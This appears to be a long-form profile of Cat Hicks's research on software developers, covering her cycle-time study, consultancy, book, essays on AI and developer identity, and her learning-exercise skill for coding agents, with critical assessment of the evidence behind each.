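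Hicks's other figure is a 25–30% difference in team effectiveness for teams that "invest in" a shared learning culture. It also rests on associations in survey data, from 3,267 developers. Elsewhere on the site, she attributes the gain to learning culture alone, "changing nothing else". A statistical model can compare people who differ in learning culture while holding its other measures constant, but that comparison cannot be used to predict what will happen when a client's team decides to improve its learning culture.

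### A year of tickets

Flournoy, Lee, Wu and Hicks studied cycle time using records of developers' work instead of developers' own reports. Cycle time is how long a ticket stays open, and managers often use it as a measure of speed. The team asked how much cycle time depends on coding time, the way developers divide up tasks, and collaboration. They used 55,619 monthly observations of 11,398 people in 216 organisations in 2022. For each month, they calculated the median time a person's tickets took to close.

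The records came from Flow, Pluralsight's own metrics product, and all four researchers worked for the company when they collected and analysed the data. The organisations had chosen to buy Flow, so they are not a random sample of employers. But developers could appear in the data without using Flow themselves, so the sample was not limited to people who like metrics.

The analysis separates differences between people from changes within one person, because the two can run in opposite directions. For example, people make more errors when they type faster than usual, yet fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones because they have had more practice. An analyst who mixed the two comparisons could conclude that speeding up improves accuracy. The cycle time data contain a similar reversal. Someone whose share of bug-report tickets was 10 percentage points higher than a colleague's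 took about 6% longer to close a ticket. But when one person's share rose by 10 points in a month, their tickets closed about 2% faster. The team suspects that people who mostly fix bugs get harder ones, while for anyone else a month of bug fixing replaces large tasks with small ones.

Coding time had one of the clearer effects. The researchers counted a coding day as any day on which a developer saved at least one change to the code. For each extra coding day a week, the coefficient is −0.0839 between people. The model works on a logarithmic scale, so the coefficient converts to a multiplier:

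e^(−0.0839) ≈ 0.92

A developer who averages one more coding day a week than a colleague has a cycle time about 8% shorter, other measured factors being equal. In a month when the same developer averages one more coding day a week than usual, their cycle time is 7.6% shorter. Developers who shared pull requests with more colleagues also closed tickets slightly faster, while those whose pull requests drew more comments took longer, perhaps because difficult changes need more discussion.

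These estimates are precise, but the effects are small compared with ordinary monthly variation. The study's coefficients imply that a typical developer has a monthly cycle time of about 14 days, and that an extra coding day a week would reduce it to about 13. Even if the developer's habits stayed the same, only half of their months would fall between roughly 6.5 and 26 days. A manager who gave the developer an extra coding day would learn almost nothing from the next month's figure. Across a large organisation, the same saving could still add up to a lot of time.

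Hicks has criticised the origins of the "10x developer" idea in a small 1968 study, and the data are also relevant to it. Cycle times varied considerably between people in the same organisation. After adjustment for the measured factors, a developer one standard deviation slower than average took about 1.9 times as long as the average colleague. The same model implies that only about one pair of colleagues in a hundred would differ tenfold. Even a tenfold difference in cycle time would not show that one developer was ten times as able, because developers don't receive the same tickets. One may get the hardest bugs, or spend half the week helping other people finish theirs. Mentoring, planning and pair programming often go unrecorded or appear under one person's name.

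Tickets are also imperfect evidence because teams open and close them by different conventions, and the researchers could not see how difficult each task was or what happened to the software afterwards. They warn managers against judging individuals by cycle time and advise them to look first for shared causes, such as too little time to code or too few collaborators. This advice fits Hicks's general view of software teams, but it also follows from how much cycle times vary. Because of that variation, a company that ran the lab's code review workshop could easily find no benefit in its developers' cycle times, even if the workshop had helped.

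## Independent research, the book and public writing, 2025 to 2026

Appfire (2025) announced on 5 February 2025 that it had bought Flow, a metrics product, from Pluralsight. On 7 May, Hicks told her followers that the Developer Success Lab was closing: "The difficult decision was made that it's time to wind the lab down." She did not say who had made the decision or why, or mention the sale of Flow. She offered to introduce colleagues who needed new jobs to employers.

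Hicks, by then vice-president of research at Pluralsight, went back to her consultancy, Catharsis. In an October 2026 interview, Heavybit's *Ep. #14, Brains in Jars with Dr. Cat Hicks*, she said that one arm of the consultancy helps engineering organisations develop strategies based on science, especially for AI, and the other publishes open research.

### What Catharsis sells and gives away

Hicks's smallest service is a 90-minute strategy session for $1,200. An "evidence audit" takes three to four weeks and assesses how a company measures its success. Catharsis will also spend six to ten weeks designing a way to change developers' behaviour and a plan for finding out whether it worked. The largest projects are original studies inside a client's company and can last months. Hicks also charges for talks, and she says in *Speaking* that the fees help support her unpaid community work.

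Hicks gives away her survey instruments, her preprints and a tool for learning while coding with AI. Most of her large client projects include a clause that gives the client its own detailed results and lets her publish anonymised findings.

The publishing clause covers most, but not all, of the large projects, so it is weaker than the lab's rule of publishing whatever it found. If companies with disappointing results were less willing to share them, the published findings would look better than the full set.

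In her sales copy, Hicks also promises more than a neutral investigator should. She writes that survey data is "garbage when it's just designed to reinforce an existing narrative", but in the same passage she offers to "show the value of the good team practices you're already trying to build". A fair evaluation might find that one of those practices has no value.

### *The Psychology of Software Teams*

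CRC Press published Hicks's book, *The Psychology of Software Teams*, on 14 July 2026, according to her site. It has 210 pages and seven chapters. Catharsis advertises it as drawing on data from more than 15,000 developers. The lab's published studies reach that total only if the 11,398 people in its cycle time data are included, so most of the 15,000 probably never took part in a survey or interview.

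The book argues mainly against what Hicks calls the "brains in jars" picture of developers. An organisation that holds this picture may prize its developers and pay them well, but it treats them as interchangeable units of pure thought. In ADI Pod's *The Psychology of Software Teams with Dr. Cat Hicks* (2026), she objects to the picture more because it is inaccurate than because it is insulting. According to her cumulative culture theory, a company that isolates its developers damages the shared problem-solving it depends on. Mind the Product reports that she also links the picture to burnout, self-censorship and a breakdown of trust.

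The third chapter, "More Bands and Fewer Rockstars", challenges the stereotype of the lone genius. Hicks told ADI Pod that the stereotype lasts because it helps the people who believe it. A young person in an unfair situation may get through by believing that enough solitary effort will overcome it. But the stereotype harms everyone else, and the star too, since a team that relies on one person can burn that person out. The free book club guide, which Hicks describes in *Updates from the Psychology of Software Teams!* (2026), includes an exercise in which readers pick some code they are proud of and work out how much of it came from documentation, a colleague's earlier work or an open-source library.

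The exercise would probably humble most programmers, but it doesn't settle whether some developers are much better than others, because two people can use the same shared knowledge very differently. Mind the Product's summary of the cycle time study overstates the findings when it reports that individual performance fluctuates "week to week" and concludes that slow periods usually come from the environment. The lab compared months, not weeks, and a slow month may mean only that a developer picked up a difficult ticket, which isn't the fault of the developer or the workplace.

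In "Conflict or Coalitions?", the fifth chapter, Hicks discusses the classic minimal group experiments, in which psychologists divide people into groups on trivial grounds and find that they soon favour their own side. Software teams have more substantial reasons to divide. On ADI Pod, she described a few engineers who shut themselves away, generate a "slop mountain" of AI-written code and leave the others to deal with it. The others become the "rigor police" and spend their days checking the code. Hicks thinks reviewers take this to mean that their experience does not matter, so she treats it as a problem of culture more than of technology.

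Her remedy is a superordinate goal, an outcome that both sides want and that matters more than their preferences about how to work. Mind the Product gives the example of developers who prefer deep solo work but can share a goal with the rest of the team without caring about the product in the same way. For the quarrel over AI, she advises a team to decide together how it will use the tools for the next month and then test whether that worked.

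Hicks also advises managers to present a change as a technical challenge that the team faces together, and to say plainly that people can always learn new skills. In her view, engineers with technical credibility can help by joking or by admitting that a day feels bad, because this makes it harder to see developers as disembodied brains. The month-long experiment is the easiest of her suggestions to check. The rest depend heavily on whether developers believe the manager, and a manager who has just announced job cuts will struggle to present AI as a shared challenge.

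The five "Critics' Reviews" that the publisher prints for the book are endorsements from people in the industry. In the most informative one, Charity Majors, co-founder and chief technology officer of the software company Honeycomb, writes that she had heard most of the concepts and arguments before, but never "defended in such a precise and scientific manner". Her account of the book's originality seems fair, since minimal groups and shared goals are old ideas in social psychology.

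### Overproduction pressure and the 18-month claim

Hicks publishes most of her current thinking in her newsletter, *Fight for the Human*. In July 2026 she used it to join a debate about "comprehension debt". In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) defines this as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands, and blames it on excessive reliance on AI and automation.

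Hicks wanted to get "past symptoms and into causes", so she published a measure of overproduction pressure, her term for a constant pull towards short-term delivery. She presented this pressure as one organisational condition that can erode understanding. According to Mind the Product, developers under this pressure stop mentoring, telling managers about problems and investing in the long-term quality of the code. All three would leave a team knowing less about its own software, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

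This change of question is useful because a manager can't easily count the lines of code that nobody understands, but can ask developers how much pressure they are under. Hicks calls the measure "field-tested", which is a modest claim. Trying out questions with working teams can show that people understand them and recognise their own situation in them. To show that pressure erodes comprehension, a researcher would need to test comprehension separately, perhaps by asking developers to predict what part of their own system will do, and find that teams whose pressure rose did worse later.

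Mind the Product adds that committed leaders can change the pressure within weeks, but cites no study. Survey scores might well change that fast, because developers whose managers have just promised them more time will probably answer more hopefully. Only a later survey could show whether they got the extra time.

According to ADI Pod's description of its September 2026 episode, teams that eased the pressure so that people had time to learn finished "roughly 18 months ahead" of the rest. This reads like a research result, but further down the same page the claim is about teams that Hicks "has seen", which had been afraid of losing their edge. The notes paraphrase her remark and do not give the number of teams, what they were ahead in, or how the 18 months was calculated.

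The figure is therefore best treated as a consultant's impression. Hicks talks to many engineering organisations, so her impression is worth something, but several things could mislead her. Teams with money, good managers and a healthy codebase can slow down most easily, and they may have been ahead already. Teams that eased the pressure and then fell behind are less likely to stay in touch with the person who recommended it. If the remark concerns AI, 18 months covers most of the time since coding agents became common, so it is hard to see how a team could have built such a lead.

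### Identity threat and the exchange with Charity Majors

Hicks has long explained developers' fear of AI by what AI threatens in them. In 2026 she connected this explanation to a larger body of research on social identity threat, a watchful state in which people expect others to devalue them because of a group they belong to. In *What helps an identity crisis?*, Hicks (2026) cites a recent project by Kroeper and colleagues, who developed a way to measure this state across nine studies with 8,533 participants.

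Psychologists have mostly studied such threats in relation to identities like gender and race. Hicks argues that professional identities can be threatened in the same way. People who see themselves as developers may feel that AI is redefining the group without their input, and may then turn to stories about "us" and "them", such as the belief that nobody who uses AI is a real developer. She says this theme has come up in several of her recent interviews with developers. In a passage from the book, she adds that developers also worry about whether their leaders and communities will have accurate and fair expectations of them.

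The extension is plausible, but her main evidence is the lab's earlier survey on AI skill threat, which she now presents as a study of identity threat. The survey measured developers' fear that their skills would become obsolete, which overlaps with expecting to be devalued but is not the same. A developer can worry about finding work while feeling respected by colleagues. She also writes that threat drains people's mental resources as measurably as doing maths all day. The survey could not detect such a drain, because it collected developers' reports of their feelings and beliefs and did not test their thinking.

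The essay is Hicks's first contribution to a public exchange with Majors, whose company, Honeycomb, had just published a series on its rules for using AI. *AI Norms & Values, Part 3 of 3* (2026) says employees remain responsible for everything they produce, so "Claude did it" is no excuse. They must read every word of an AI-generated document before sending it to a colleague. The company considers it rude to spend five minutes generating code and expect someone else to review it for two or three hours, but asking for a five-minute opinion is fine. It also expects standards to rise, and employees who choose not to use AI must still meet them.

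Majors is interested in norms as working agreements, while Hicks sees them as shared beliefs that people use to judge what is happening to them. When a team consults her, she asks what its members are being told, openly or not, about who belongs and what leads to success. People under threat constantly ask themselves the same questions, which tires them.

On Hicks's account, Honeycomb's rules on reviewing should lower the threat, because they tell people what they can expect from each other. But a developer who takes pride in writing code by hand could take the rule on rising standards to mean that the company no longer values people like them, and an assurance that AI is only a tool may not help. Majors and Hicks are friendly collaborators, and so far they have done more to develop a shared position than to test it.

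In a 2025 interview, Heavybit's *Ep. #85, AI/LLM in Software Teams*, a host proposed that people who see code as art tend to dislike AI, while people who care about the product like it. Hicks replied that there was something "true and beautiful" in writing about craft, but that it could not resolve every dilemma. She thought some people would benefit a lot from a little programming but never love it, and that it was "a little unkind" to demand that everyone work at her own technical depth. She also asked developers to consider how software had already taken money and credit away from people in other professions, such as artists and writers.

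Hicks also regularly co-hosts *Change, Technically*, a podcast that ranges further from software. In an episode she promoted in July 2025, the hosts used the Star Wars series *Andor* to discuss the psychology of resistance. They drew on the psychologist Dominic Packer's model of dissent, in which committed members of a group may oppose its norms because they think the norms harm the group. In the book's last chapter, "Fighting Dirty for Good Culture", Hicks encourages a similar kind of loyal trouble-making at work.

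### How to judge what AI is worth

Many companies try to judge what they are getting from AI coding tools by counting the tokens, or units of text, that their AI systems process, or by measuring how quickly pull requests go through. Biberovic, in *Tokens and PR velocity won't tell you*, reports on a conference talk in which Hicks argued that such efforts mostly fail because companies have no theory of how AI is supposed to cause the benefit they hope for, and that more dashboards will not fix this. Her example was early electricity, which people judged by counting deaths, light output and hours of labour saved. Those measures were sensible, but none would have shown what factories could do once their owners redesigned them around electric motors.

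In the 2025 interview, Hicks said companies tend to ask whether AI made each developer faster or happier, a question that frightens people and often misleads. She would also ask whether the codebase is fit for AI to work on and what kind of company is adopting it. She recommends that leaders and developers agree in advance what to measure, for how long, and how they will respond to either result. In her experience, people who expect opposite results can still agree on the plan. She also warns against relying on averages, since a tool may be good for one kind of work and bad for another.

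Agreeing on the plan first makes it harder to choose flattering numbers afterwards, much as pre-registration does in research. But Hicks judges a lasting return by what happens to people's abilities, and a company that follows her advice will find that the hardest outcome to measure. She told ADI Pod that working developers have no good instruments for assessing their own skills.

### A tool for learning while coding with agents

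Hicks warns about AI's effect on skill but also criticises alarm about it. On the Catharsis site, she warns leaders that juniors who never learned to debug will be their mid-level developers in three years. On ADI Pod, she criticised the "deficit mindset" of people who expect AI to melt our brains. When laboratory studies find that people can't remember what they just solved with AI, she asks whether anyone remembers what they copy and paste. The two views are compatible if the damage depends on how people use the tools. She thinks ten minutes of real effort can make a difference, and in early 2026 she released a free tool based on that idea.

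The tool, *learning-opportunities*, is a "skill", a set of written instructions that a coding agent loads and follows. It works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The instructions tell the agent to offer an exercise of 10 to 15 minutes when the developer asks why something works, or at a natural pause after significant work, such as creating new files, changing the structure of a database or using a technique the developer doesn't know. If the developer declines or completes two exercises, the agent makes no more offers in that session. *A Claude Code and Codex Skill for Deliberate Skill Development* (2026) describes an optional add-on that prompts the agent to consider an exercise each time the developer saves a change to the project's history.

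There are six types of exercise:

| Exercise | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Says what the code will do, then watches it run and considers any surprise |
| Generation | Sketches a solution before seeing the agent's |
| Trace the path | Walks through the program step by step, predicting each move |
| Debug this | Explains what would go wrong in a given case, and why |
| Teach it back | Explains a component as if to a new colleague |
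| Retrieval check-in | Recalls the last session's work at the start of a new one |

In a prediction exercise, a coding agent that has just changed how an online shop stores delivery addresses might ask the user what will happen to an old order that has no address. It must then wait for a reply. Hicks found that coding agents tend to answer their own questions, so the instructions tell them not to. She also had to suppress the suggested replies that can appear on the screen. She warns users that the waiting may be frustrating, because they are used to an agent that gives complete answers.

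The design is based on several findings from research on learning. People remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, and accepting generated code removes that step. Recalling something strengthens the memory more than seeing it again, and people retain material longer when they spread out their study than when they cram. People also mistake ease for understanding, so tidy code can leave them thinking they know more than they do. In a newsletter essay that Stephens (2026) excerpts in *Cognitive Helmets for the AI Bicycle*, Hicks explains that even guessing the answer to a question before learning the material helps people remember it, possibly because the attempt shows them where the gaps are.

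Hicks follows a similar routine. She told ADI Pod that she codes with an agent for about 45 minutes, then pauses for an exercise to build and test a mental model of the work. A companion tool called *orient* prepares lessons on an unfamiliar codebase. It is based on research into how expert developers sample the important parts of a program instead of reading it all, and it addresses the same problem Hicks worked on at Travrse in 2017.

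The learning principles are well supported in general, but with this tool, unlike a textbook, the same agent writes the code, chooses the questions and responds to the answers. If it misinterprets the code, it may teach the mistake with great confidence. Exercises in which the developer runs the program offer some protection, and much more than "Teach it back", because the result does not depend on the agent's interpretation.

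Participation is also voluntary, and developers under heavy pressure to overproduce have the least time to take part. Hicks herself argues that a team's environment determines whether a good practice survives, so a tool for individuals may mostly reach people whose teams already let them learn.

The tool had 507 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub about a month after its release, according to SourcePulse's *learning-opportunities*, and SkillsCat later counted 2,095. Hicks says on the Catharsis site that several hundred engineers are testing it in the field. *Open Research Call* describes her research on the tool, which consists of interviews lasting about half an hour. Nobody is paid, and Hicks is the only researcher on the project. She plans to publish the anonymised findings. The interviews should show where the exercises annoy people and how people adapt them,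 but they can't show whether users become better developers. People who volunteer to talk about a free learning tool are also likely to be those who enjoy learning.

Teams can also run their own trial with a playbook that comes with the tool. It includes questions from the lab's surveys to ask before and after the trial, advice to look at the spread of answers as well as the average, and a "team boast", a fill-in-the-blanks paragraph to send to senior managers. A before-and-after survey with no comparison group is weak evidence, and Hicks herself tells prospective clients that a rise in numbers the week after a launch does not establish what caused it.

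A randomised trial would be a better test of Hicks's tool, and it is feasible, since Anthropic has already run one with software developers to examine whether AI assistance undermines their skills. Researchers could randomly assign developers who use agents to either the exercises or an ordinary break of the same length, and some weeks later ask both groups to explain and repair code without help.
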